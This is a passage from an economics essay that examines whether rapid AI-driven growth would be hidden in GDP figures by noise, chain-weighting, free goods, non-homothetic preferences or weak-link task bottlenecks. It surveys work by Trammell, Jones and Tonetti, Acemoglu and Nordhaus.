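The formula underestimates the wait for small changes because it takes the old trend as known. If an economist has to estimate that trend from the 23 years between 1973 and 1995, the wait for a 1-point rise goes from 14 years to about 35 (with *s* at 1.5). The economist also has to guess when the change began, and someone who tries many starting dates will eventually find one that seems to fit. Edge and colleagues report a test that allows for this search. It found only weak evidence of a break in nonfarm productivity growth over 1948–2003,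 with a p-value of about 10%, though a test for one break works poorly when a fall is followed by an equal rise.

Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, because recessions and recoveries continue from one calendar year into the next. Five good years in one boom are therefore weaker evidence of a change in trend than five independent good years. If the noise in one year has a correlation of 0.3 with the noise in the next, the variance of a long average nearly doubles, and the 14 years become about 26.

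Revisions are a worse problem because statisticians often change a whole run of years together, as they did in 1999, and averaging can't remove an error that all the years share. If the recent figures share an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the wait to detect a 1-point rise goes from 14 years to about 32. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, no number of unrevised years is enough, and the economist has to wait for better data.

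None of this would hide a large change for long. With the same 0.5-point shared error, a 3-point rise takes 1.9 years to detect instead of 1.6. A 10-point rise would put a single year's figure almost seven standard deviations above the old trend. A rebound from a deep slump could produce such a figure, but people would know about the slump, and the rebound would soon end.

Quarterly figures need more care because they vary so much. Kahn and Rich found that productivity growth had been above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters since 1947. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Washington think tank FAI, fits a simple forecasting model to GDP growth since late 2020. One quarter of growth at an annual rate of 5% is within the model's normal range, but one at 10% is well outside it.

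The J-curve can't hide explosive growth either. If unmeasured investment grew 20 percentage points faster than capital, it would have to make up about 47% of everything the economy produced (η) for true TFP growth of 10% to be measured as 1%.

A gradual rise in growth could still hide the early part of an explosion. Suppose growth starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year. With *s* at 1.5 and the old trend known, the average takes about 17 years to pass the test, and by then growth is around 3.7%. If growth rises by a full point every year, the average passes in a little over three years, when growth is just above 5%.

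## How the calculation of real GDP can hide abundance

More years of data help separate a change in trend from noise only if the change shows up in real GDP. Chain-weighting weights the growth of each good by its share of spending, so a good that becomes cheap can lose most of its influence on the growth rate even though people use far more of it.

### How a cheap good loses weight

As a formula, growth over a short period is

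growth = σ₁*g*₁ + σ₂*g*₂ + … + σₙ*g*ₙ

where *g*₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good, σ₁ is its share of all spending, and so on for each good.

Suppose a good starts out as 10% of total spending. Each year its quantity grows by 30% and its price falls by 40%, so spending on it falls by 22%. Spending on everything else stays the same.

| Year | Quantity | Share of spending | Points added to growth |
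|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 3.1% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 0.9% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.08% | 0.02 |

A good loses weight in GDP when its price falls and people don't buy enough more of it to make up for the lower price. If people had bought 67% more of this good each year, their spending on it would have held steady, and it would have kept adding 6.7 points to growth every year.

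### Apples and brass

Wentworth (2021) notes in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* that American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960. Yet he thinks a laptop or smartphone like his would have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income then, if anyone could have made one at all.

Wentworth explains the puzzle with an economy that produces 3 units of apples and 3 units of brass, each priced at $1. The next year, a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units. Nothing changes for apples. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it grows by only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. Wentworth argues that real GDP uses recent prices and so mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He concludes that GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because something would remain hard to produce, such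 as paintings by the old masters.

The United States stopped using a single year's prices in 1996, as Wentworth acknowledges. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, explains the replacement, which calculates growth between neighbouring periods at both the old and the new prices and takes the geometric average. For apples and brass that gives

√(3 × 1.36) ≈ 2.02

so the official method would report that output had doubled in a year. Wentworth thinks that chaining makes little difference to the long-run lesson, but it makes a large difference to what people would see at the time. We can test both claims by repeating the jump, with the price of brass falling tenfold and its quantity rising fivefold each time.

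| Jump | Brass's share of spending beforehand | Growth at old prices | Growth at new prices | Official method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 3.00-fold | 1.36-fold | 2.02-fold |
| Second | 33% | 2.33-fold | 1.19-fold | 1.67-fold |
| Third | 20% | 1.80-fold | 1.10-fold | 1.41-fold |
| Fourth | 11% | 1.44-fold | 1.05-fold | 1.23-fold |

After four jumps, people have 625 times as much brass. Output has grown 313-fold at the original prices, 5.8-fold in the chained index and by 6% at the final prices. Wentworth is right that brass counts for less and less in real GDP, but the GDP curve is far from smooth while that happens.

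The result depends heavily on brass starting with half of all spending. If brass had started with 1%, the first jump would have raised the chained index by only 2.2%, which could be mistaken for one good year of ordinary growth. A technology that becomes cheap before people spend much on it can therefore have little effect on measured real GDP.

### The choice of prices

The same problem affected actual American figures. Whelan calculates that output in 1998 grew by 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computers were expensive in 1970, so valuing the huge increase in computing power in 1998 at 1970 prices adds a lot to measured growth.

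In an update to his post, Wentworth suggests using old prices to judge how strange the future would look to people today. But at 1970 prices, growth in 1998 passed the 30% threshold for explosive growth, and nobody living through it thought the economy was growing explosively. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) objects to old prices by imagining that someone turns the oceans into orange juice. Output at today's prices would be astronomical, but people would just have free orange juice.

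Chaining has a drawback too, because the parts of real GDP no longer add up to the total. Real GDP grew by 3.8% a year in 1996–98. Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output from real GDP understates growth in the rest of the economy, putting it at only 2.1% a year. Subtracting AI equipment from real GDP could lead to the same mistake.

### Is the small weight an error?

Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-author on explosive growth, replied to Wentworth that the weights are appropriate. People buy more of a good until another dollar spent on it is worth about as much to them as a dollar spent on anything else. Prices therefore reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers, and growth in real GDP over a short period measures how much better off the extra goods make them. He gives the example of wine made in 2058, which nobody can buy today at any price. It will be easy to get in 2058, but this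 change won't make the year revolutionary.

The brass example supports him. If people had bought ten times as much brass after the first price cut, the official method would have shown 3.16-fold growth, compared with 1.28-fold growth if they had bought only twice as much. The index differs because people's demand for brass differs, even though the technology is the same.

Wentworth replied that he was instead asking whether anyone could tell from a GDP curve that a revolution in production had taken place. They often couldn't if the revolution was in goods that people soon have enough of. Erdil also accepts that his defence applies only to small changes. A price reflects the value of the last transistor someone buys, not the value of having transistors at all, so real GDP can't measure how much life has improved since 1960 without further assumptions about what people want. It would be enough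 to assume, for example, that people always spend the same share of their income on each good.

### Free goods and disappearing drugs

A good that costs nothing from the day it appears accounts for no spending, so it adds nothing to real GDP growth. Statisticians also miss part of the benefit when a new good starts at a price well below what some people would have paid. The GDP-B project (the B stands for "benefits"), led by Brynjolfsson, tries to measure these missing benefits. According to Trammell, it regularly surveys people about how much they would need to be paid to give up new products, especially free software.

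Suppose 200 million people would each have to be paid $500 a year to give up a free AI service. The service is then worth $100 billion a year to them. In a $30 trillion economy, counting all of that benefit in one year would raise growth that year by about a third of a percentage point. To hide an extra 3 percentage points of growth every year, free services would have to provide $900 billion in new benefits each year, which could happen, but people would surely notice.

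DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, expects large gains for users that GDP doesn't count, and suggests that measured productivity could even fall. To sell the same product, Amazon will need AI models, computing centres and AI programmers as well as its warehouses and lorries. These would add to its costs but not to measured output, much like the uncounted investment in the productivity J-curve, but customers would benefit straight away.

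Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, has made a broader version of the argument for years. In *Is productivity growth becoming irrelevant?*, Turner (2017) suggested that GDP per person may become a weaker measure of welfare as people get richer. The Japan Times (2018) reported his view that we should expect rapid innovation and slow measured productivity growth to occur together. Turner (2025) applied this to AI: "The more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP."

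He imagines a drug in 2070 that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health, made in automated factories that run on cheap fusion power. Because the drug would cost almost nothing, it would count for almost nothing in GDP. Its share of spending would indeed be tiny, but its effect on the chained index of real GDP depends on how it became cheap. Suppose the drug is scarce at first and takes 10% of spending, then its price gradually falls a hundredfold and people take ten times as much. Its share drops to about 1%, but along the way it raises real GDP by about 10%, and later price falls don't erase that gain. If the drug is nearly free from the first day, almost none of its benefit shows up in the index.

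Turner also expects slow growth because much work goes into competing with rivals. If AI lets one law firm search every precedent, the opposing firm will do the same, and neither will gain a lasting advantage. AI may then be widely used in the law without adding to output or welfare, in which case GDP would not be hiding any abundance.

### Better off with slower growth

Better surveys could in principle account for free goods. Trammell's main argument concerns a problem that even perfect surveys would not fix, which comes from how people's spending changes as they get richer.

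Economists call preferences homothetic if someone whose budget doubles buys twice as much of everything. Rich and poor people with the same homothetic preferences would divide their spending in the same way. Real preferences are non-homothetic, so spending shares change with income. Trammell points out that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. If everyone had the same homothetic preferences, real consumption would always rise when people became better off, and its final level wouldn't depend on the order in which inventions arrived, but neither is guaranteed with real preferences.

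In Trammell's first example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity of food grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once people have a reasonable supply of performances, the quantity of those grows by 1% a year. The satisfaction that people get from a quantity *c* of either good is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* − 1 / [(θ − 1)(*c* + *c̄*)^(θ − 1)]

where θ is above one and *c̄* is set so that consuming nothing gives no satisfaction. The important feature is the ceiling, *ū*. However much food people have, food alone can't take them past it.

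Extra food soon matters less than extra music, so music takes a growing share of spending and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. If θ is 2 and people already have plenty of both goods, music's share takes about 57 years to rise from 50% to 90%. Measured growth drops from 3% to 1.4% over that time, even though people have music in addition to the same amount of food they would have had without the invention.

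If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would fall further. People would then have the same food as in a world that never had quartets, but their real GDP would be lower. Two economies that produce identical goods can therefore have different real GDP because of what they produced earlier.

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) says that economists have understood this problem since the 1970s but commonly ignore it. To show why a ceiling on satisfaction is plausible, it uses the example of Nathan Rothschild, an enormously rich banker who died of an infection in 1836, before antibiotics existed. In an earlier paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that growth models without new products typically understate the benefits of growth.

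The argument is related to the idea that slow tasks can hold back production, but it applies even if people no longer do any tasks. In an example from 2025, Trammell imagines an economy growing at 2% a year until a breakthrough automates the production of every existing good and makes a new one possible. Productivity then grows by 30% a year for 14 years, for both the existing goods and the new one. After that, output of the existing goods doubles every year, but productivity in the new good stops improving. By then only one sixty-seventh of spending goes to the existing goods, so measured growth is 1.5% a year, lower than before the breakthrough.

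Even in this example, the transformation would be obvious in the figures, because GDP would first grow by 30% a year for 14 years. The later figures would hide the fact that production of the old good was still growing explosively.

### Every good becomes free and growth stays constant

Trammell's second model goes further, because every good eventually becomes free. It has infinitely many goods, which become free one after another at known dates. A good becomes easier to produce as its date approaches. When the time left is *i*, a unit of spending buys 1/*i* units of the good. Satisfaction from each good again has a ceiling.

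People take as much as they like of the free goods and spend their money on those that will become free next. They buy −ln(*i*) units of a good that is *i* periods from being free, and none of the goods more than one period away. The share of spending that goes to goods at that stage is proportional to −*i* ln(*i*), and their quantity grows at a rate of −1/(*i* ln(*i*)). The product of the two is constant, so goods at every stage contribute equally to growth. Total growth is always 400% per period, or 2% a year if a period lasts 200 years.

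| Years until the good is free | Units per unit of spending | Growth in its quantity, per year | Share of spending on goods due in the same year | Points added to total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1.1 | 5.3% | 0.19% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.4% | 0.69% | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.2% | 0.46% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | 10.9% | 0.09% | 0.01 |

Output of a good grows explosively in the last two years before it becomes free, but by then people already have nearly all they want of it, so the good has little weight in real GDP growth. Trammell compares this with books: anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, and readers spend their money on new books.

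Non-homothetic preferences are essential here too. If people kept spending a fixed share of their budget on each good as it approached its date, the good's growth rate would rise without limit, and so would measured growth.

The model makes growth steady by assuming a particular timetable of inventions, so it shows that this outcome is possible but not that it is likely. Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain the steady growth of the richest economies. He cites James Bessen's finding that important categories of goods gained a larger share of the economy as they became abundant, then later lost it.

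He also argues that more inventions could mean slower growth. Suppose a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity by 5% a year if they all work on one good. If they divide their work evenly among five goods, they raise it by 1% a year in each. People may well prefer having five goods, but an economy with five grows more slowly. Real GDP is still a good guide to which countries are richer today, or whether people are better off than a century ago. Trammell objects to using its growth rate to choose between possible futures twenty or more years ahead.

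### A steady flow of new goods

In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Ryo Horii (2023) reaches a similar result without explosive growth. The model assumes a constant population and a constant number of new goods each year. As each good ages, its quality-adjusted price falls relative to those of newer goods, and people spend only a limited amount on very old goods. Under these conditions, measured GDP can grow at a constant percentage rate forever, even though the quantity, quality and number of goods never grow exponentially.

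Suppose total spending is the same every year and the prices of existing goods fall by 2% a year on average. With price changes removed, real growth is 2% every year. That can happen even if each household always buys the same number of products and simply replaces the oldest with the newest. In Horii's notation,

*g* = −∫ σ(τ) *d* ln *p*(τ)

where σ(τ) is the share of spending on goods of age τ and *p*(τ) is their price relative to the newest good. Growth is the average rate at which these relative prices fall, weighted by spending.

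The number of new goods a year doesn't appear in this formula. Measured growth could therefore stay the same even if people invented twice as many goods each year, as long as prices and spending shares followed the same pattern as goods aged. Horii's model shows that we can't infer from a steady growth rate how many new goods people are getting. It doesn't show that faster invention would go unnoticed, because in practice a large increase in new products would probably change the pattern of prices and spending.

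In Horii's model, measured GDP tends to understate the benefit of growth rather than exaggerate it, because it captures only part of what new goods are worth. He asks whether you would prefer to live 200 years ago if you could have as much money as you liked. If no sum would persuade you, because modern medicine didn't exist, then the gain since that time is infinite by one standard measure.

### When robots can make everything

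Trammell also makes a strong case that full automation would make measured growth very high. If robots can produce everything, including more robots, the growth rate equals the share of output reinvested multiplied by the number of robots each robot could build in a year. If a fifth of output is reinvested and each robot could build one robot a year, the economy grows by 20% a year. Better technology would raise that further. Some octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, which suggests to Trammell that the physical limit on reproduction is extremely high.

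He adds that robots working a hundred times faster than people could fit the next thousand years of invention into ten years. But some research may have to happen in sequence, and robots might invent different goods, not just the same ones sooner. New goods could slow measured growth, as in his models, or speed it up if they are easy to produce in large quantities.

If full automation happens, he considers growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate a natural central case, but his range is enormous. He puts a quarter of the probability on a peak less than ten times today's growth rate and another quarter on a peak more than a trillion times as high. He also gives about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human company, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen tenfold. Together these give

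1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

so he thinks it about equally likely that growth will peak above or below ten times today's rate.

Trammell's models show that 2% growth is compatible with abundance, but his odds imply that growth is much less than 50% likely to stay so close to its old rate. The lower half of his odds also includes growth of 10% or 20% a year, which no one could overlook, so the chance that the transformation stays hidden is less than even.

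He suggests different measures for different purposes. Energy use would show how quickly an economy is consuming physical resources. To judge living standards, he and Jones look at how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death implicitly values their life at $10 million. That value can rise as life becomes more worth living, even if extra spending on existing goods adds little.

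Trammell tentatively accepts that real GDP growth may be a reasonable proxy for how fast the world seems to be changing, if people pay attention to goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them. People who have moved on to new goods whose output grows slowly may hardly notice that factories can make the old ones in unlimited amounts. If Trammell is right, Karpathy's combination of 2% growth and an "extremely foreign" world is less likely than it appears from the models alone. However, free services weaken the proxy, because people can spend hours a day on a service they don't pay for.

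## Simulated automation when some tasks stay with people

Trammell's highest growth rates require robots that can make everything, including more robots. If people still have to do some essential tasks, output may grow slowly no matter how good machines become at the rest, and low growth figures would then be accurate. Economists study this possibility with task models, which treat production as a long list of tasks, some done by machines and some by people.

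### Why slow tasks limit output

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer developed a theory of weak links called the O-ring theory. According to Conversable Economist, it is named after the cheap rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Task models usually describe weak links with this equation:

*Y* = (α₁*Y*₁^(−*k*) + α₂*Y*₂^(−*k*) + …)^(−1/*k*), with *k* = (1 − *e*)/*e*

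Here *Y* is total output, *Y*₁ is how much of the first task is done, α₁ is that task's importance, and *e* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If *e* is below one, *k* is positive, so a task done in unlimited amounts adds nothing to the sum in brackets. The other tasks still add to it, so output stays finite.

With two equally important tasks and an *e* of 0.5, the equation is the same as for average speed over two equal distances. If someone drives the first half ten times as fast, their average speed rises by only 82%. Even if the first half took no time, the average would only double. Each task's share of total costs corresponds to each half's share of the driving time, so the first task's share falls from half to 9% when machines make it ten times as productive.

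Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Computing power has grown enormously since the 1970s, but *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income paid to owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti set *e* at 0.3, partly because studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those values as upper limits, since firms in these studies could also change which tasks they automated.

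The elasticity between labour and AI may not be fixed, however. *AI and Scale* (2026) models automation by computer vision, where firms must pay a fixed cost to train a system before they can use it. It projects that by 2035 the technology will reach 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers. Over that period the elasticity falls from above one to below one, so AI replaces workers easily at first and less easily later.

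### How automation can keep growth steady

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones ask whether automation is compatible with constant growth and a stable capital share, the part of national income paid to owners of machines, buildings, software and other capital. In their model, the capital share can stay stable as machines take over more tasks, rather than climbing towards 100%, because two effects can cancel out. Each newly automated task moves income from workers to owners of capital, while the work that machines already do becomes plentiful and cheap, which reduces its share of costs.

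Suppose machines take over a fixed fraction *x* of the remaining tasks each year. The people who did them move to the tasks that are left, so each of those gets more labour. In a simple version of the model, growth in output per person settles at

growth = *x* / (1 − *e*)

If *e* is 0.3 and machines take over 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays at 2% a year. Every fifty years, machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, and output per person rises about 2.7-fold. The capital share also becomes constant if people keep investing the same share of income.

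Clancy used a model by the same economists to explain steady American growth, but in his version research tasks get harder every year. Here growth is steady even if no task gets harder. If machines could never do some of the tasks, though, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

### Making half the economy free

The same equation gives the gain from making some tasks free. If those tasks account for a share *s* of all costs, they also account for a share *s* of the sum in brackets. When machines can do unlimited amounts of them, that part of the sum disappears and output is multiplied by

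(1 − *s*)^(−*e*/(1 − *e*))

Jones's illustrative calculation, in which AI takes over all cognitive labour and GDP rises by 19%, fits this formula. With its *s* of 50% and an *e* of 0.2, the formula gives 2^0.25, or 1.19. In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive workers receive a third of GDP and that *e* is 0.3, which also gives a gain of 19%, though they report it as 18%.

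| Share of costs made free | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

At low elasticities, output grows only a few times larger even if almost everything can be produced for free. The gain becomes enormous if AI can do nearly all tasks and the remaining ones are fairly easy to replace. At an elasticity of one, making any task free would make output infinite.

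These figures leave out the important effect of displaced workers moving to other tasks, because the formula holds the amount of work on those tasks fixed. Suppose cognitive workers, physical workers and owners of capital each receive a third of income, and the cognitive workers all move into physical work and are just as good at it. With an *e* of 0.3, GDP then rises by 48%. Spread over twenty years, that would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth, doubling the historical rate.

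Real displaced workers would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Some would move to other tasks within their own jobs. Radiologists, for example, do much more than read scans. Jones notes that there are more of them now, and with higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also use the task model to explain past growth. They have data on output, workers and capital, but no official statistics show what share of tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each task at different dates. By these estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

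Surprisingly, switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first. A firm switches when the two cost the same, so on that day it saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti write this as

TFP growth = general improvement + capital share × machines' lead

General improvement includes people getting better at their tasks. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people do. For private business since 1950, general improvement was at most −0.1% a year and the lead was at least 3.6 points. With an average capital share of 35%, that gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. A machine that kept that lead for twenty years after replacing a worker would be about twice as productive at the task as the worker.

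This model produced the estimate that private business would have lost 87% of its TFP growth without new automation after 1950. The same calculation was made for five industries.

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Remaining tasks automated per year | Machines' lead (minimum) | Growth lost without new automation (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
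| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

Without new automation, the tasks that machines did in 1950 would have become so cheap that almost no income would have gone to capital by 2023. Further improvements to those machines would then have hardly mattered. The loss from having no new automation is smaller in the industries measured from 1987, partly because it had less time to build up.

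The method assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. This is plausible, since tasks that people find hard, such as complicated arithmetic, are often easy for machines. The estimates from ChatGPT are a bigger problem. If automation was only half as fast as estimated, the minimum lead of machines in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation may explain almost none of past growth. The share of growth lost also depends on the elasticity *e*. It is 57% if *e* is 0.1 and 134%, more than all the growth, if *e* is 0.5.

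The estimate of automation's contribution to past growth has also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft attributed essentially all TFP growth in private business since 1950 to automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past economic growth at around half. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would probably change.

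### The simulated future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti generate new ideas within the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks in both production and research. Output then rises, which pays for more research.

They choose the model's settings to match automation and capital shares between 1950 and 2023, and simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls this second future "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides from May 2026.

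| Draft and scenario | Growth in income per person | Income compared with constant growth |
|---|---|---|
| January, historical pace | at least 5% eventually | 4% higher in 2040, 19% higher in 2060 |
| March, historical pace | 2.5% in 2075 | 13% higher in 2060 |
| March, computer pace | about 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| May slides, computer pace | 13% in 2040 | 3.2 times as high in 2040 |

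Each scenario has three versions. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, 3% of tasks stay with people forever. In the third, the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At the historical pace, growth explodes in the first version and eventually falls to about 0.5% a year in the second, but income per person is indistinguishable across all three versions for about 75 years. At the computer industry's pace, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

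The difference between the scenarios depends on a number Φ that measures the strength of the feedback. In the long run, each 1% of growth in total output supports Φ% of growth in output per person. If population grows at a rate *n*, output per person settles at a growth rate of

*g* = Φ*n* / (1 − Φ)

as long as Φ is below one. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 at the historical pace, which implies that growth would eventually approach 19% a year with 1% population growth. At the computer industry's pace, Φ is 2.06.

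The American economy is very close to the dividing line. By an approximation in the March draft, Φ reaches one when machines take over 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year, and the measured pace is 1.7%. At 2% a year, Φ would be about 1.1 and growth would eventually explode. At half the measured pace, Φ would be under 0.6 and growth would settle at about 1.3% a year. The January settings put Φ above one and the March settings put it just below, and ChatGPT's estimates are far too inaccurate to show which side the economy is on.

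The slow acceleration also depends on an assumption that has little to do with AI. The model matches history only if other influences on productivity reduced growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. In the simulation, this drag gradually disappears. Once it is gone, growth is at least 0.6 points higher than it would otherwise be, which is more than the whole rise from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. There is also little historical evidence of an acceleration. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, automation in private business has slowed slightly since 2000.

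The fast scenario begins in 2020 with growth already above 4% a year, but American income per person hasn't grown that fast on average since then. The scenario is therefore more useful for showing what would happen if machines everywhere began to improve at the computer industry's pace than for forecasting particular years.

### Objections to the slow path

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will persuade people who expect AI to transform growth. Almost nothing in the model is specific to AI, and its settings come from decades when AI could do very little. The model assumes that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, but real firms would aim research at whichever tasks were holding them back, because improving those would be most profitable.

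But as Clancy argued, rising wages have long given firms this incentive to automate the remaining work, and growth stayed near 2%. The objection is stronger if AI makes such research much more likely to succeed, and Coey suggests that AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better hypotheses.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a third input that firms could build up through investment. But the model already allows machines to replace people completely at a task, so digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that the model leaves to people, or if firms could expand their numbers faster than other capital. His suggestion that people and machines might work together on the slow tasks would change the model more. If AI made a nurse or an electrician more productive, those tasks would hold output back less, even if people kept doing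 them.

The March draft appeared two and a half weeks after Coey's post. Its faster scenario partly addresses his concern about speed, but the model still has a single stock of ideas and no tasks that people and machines do together.

The blogger at Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger thinks robots will match typical human workers at general labour by around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for at least several decades people will keep some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. After that, the blogger expects weak links to remain, but mostly in things like energy rather than human labour.

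This would greatly change the model's results, because limits on energy or materials might ease much faster than limits on the number of people. But there is little evidence for the timing. Bayesian Investor relies partly on measurements by the research organisation METR, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks, and assumes that the pattern extends to physical work. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because they are still spreading more than twenty years after driverless vehicles competed in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

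Bayesian Investor also claims that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity, not the pace of automation. The approximation for Φ suggests that both matter. Raising *e* from 0.3 to 0.5 with everything else fixed increases Φ from about 1 to 1.3, while raising the pace of automation from 1.7% to 4% doubles it.

### Acemoglu's small estimate and the case for explosive growth

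Acemoglu's forecast is much lower than the results of any of these simulations. Jones and Tonetti give it as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year over the next decade. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will profitably take over by the average cost saving per task. With about 5% of tasks and savings of about 14%, the total gain over ten years is 0.7%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel dispute some of his empirical choices and get an extra 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

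Erdil and Besiroglu, in their review of the arguments for explosive growth, start from AI that can replace people across most of the economy. They rely largely on the theory of ideas that Besiroglu put to Clancy, and add that automating many tasks within a short period would itself raise output enormously. They examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. Even so, they conclude only that explosive growth is plausible and that high confidence isn't yet justified.

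The two differ mainly in how much of the economy's work they assume AI will take over within a short period. Acemoglu considers a small share over ten years, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider nearly all of it. If AI did only 5% of the economy's work and *e* were 0.3, even unlimited productivity at those tasks would raise output by just over 2%, ignoring what the displaced workers did next. If AI could do everything, Acemoglu's method of adding up small savings would no longer apply.

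They would still disagree about cases in between, where the elasticity matters most. Besiroglu told Clancy that automating three quarters of tasks could raise output tenfold to a hundredfold. If those tasks accounted for three quarters of costs, and all their workers and capital moved to the remaining tasks, a gain that large would require an *e* between about 0.4 and 0.7. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, output would rise about sevenfold. Jones therefore argues that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates much.

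### How long the acceleration would stay hidden

The three possible futures in the simulation look alike for 75 years, but growth starts rising immediately in all of them, so the acceleration could be detected before they diverge. At the historical pace, income in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth, so average growth over the forty years is about 0.3 percentage points higher. If growth varies from year to year by 1.5 points, as in the calculation for the computer boom, the standard error of a forty-year average is 0.24 points. The increase is about 1.3 standard errors, too small to pass the test. If the gap kept widening at the same rate, the test would need roughly sixty years to detect the acceleration.

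At the computer industry's pace, growth is more than 2 percentage points above its old rate from the beginning, and about three years of data would be enough to detect the change. In the same model, then, the acceleration could stay hidden for about three years or for most of a lifetime, depending on the pace. The growth figures would also show a change long before they showed whether growth would eventually explode.

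In the slow scenario, weak links keep growth low, and noise makes the small increase hard to detect. The model treats output as a single good and has no new products, so the index does not hide any growth. In Trammell's examples, new goods lower measured growth, and this effect could delay detection further.

The simulation also leaves out sudden changes in what machines can do. If a machine's cost falls gradually, firms switch when it matches the worker's, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. But an AI system could arrive at a tenth of the worker's cost. If this happened for tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs, output would rise by about 6% with an *e* of 0.3, once every firm had adopted the system and the displaced workers had found equally productive jobs. That rise would be obvious if it happened in one year. Spread over twenty years, it would add only 0.3 percentage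 points a year to growth, far too little to detect in that time.

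## Nordhaus's tests for a singularity and their readings in 2026

The slow acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's simulation would take about sixty years to show up reliably in income figures. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for other changes that would have to occur as an economy approached a singularity. He derived seven tests from economic theory and applied them to American data. Five were negative, and the other two implied that a singularity was about a century away. A team at Stanford now publishes regular measurements of some of the quantities used in these tests.

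### The model behind the tests

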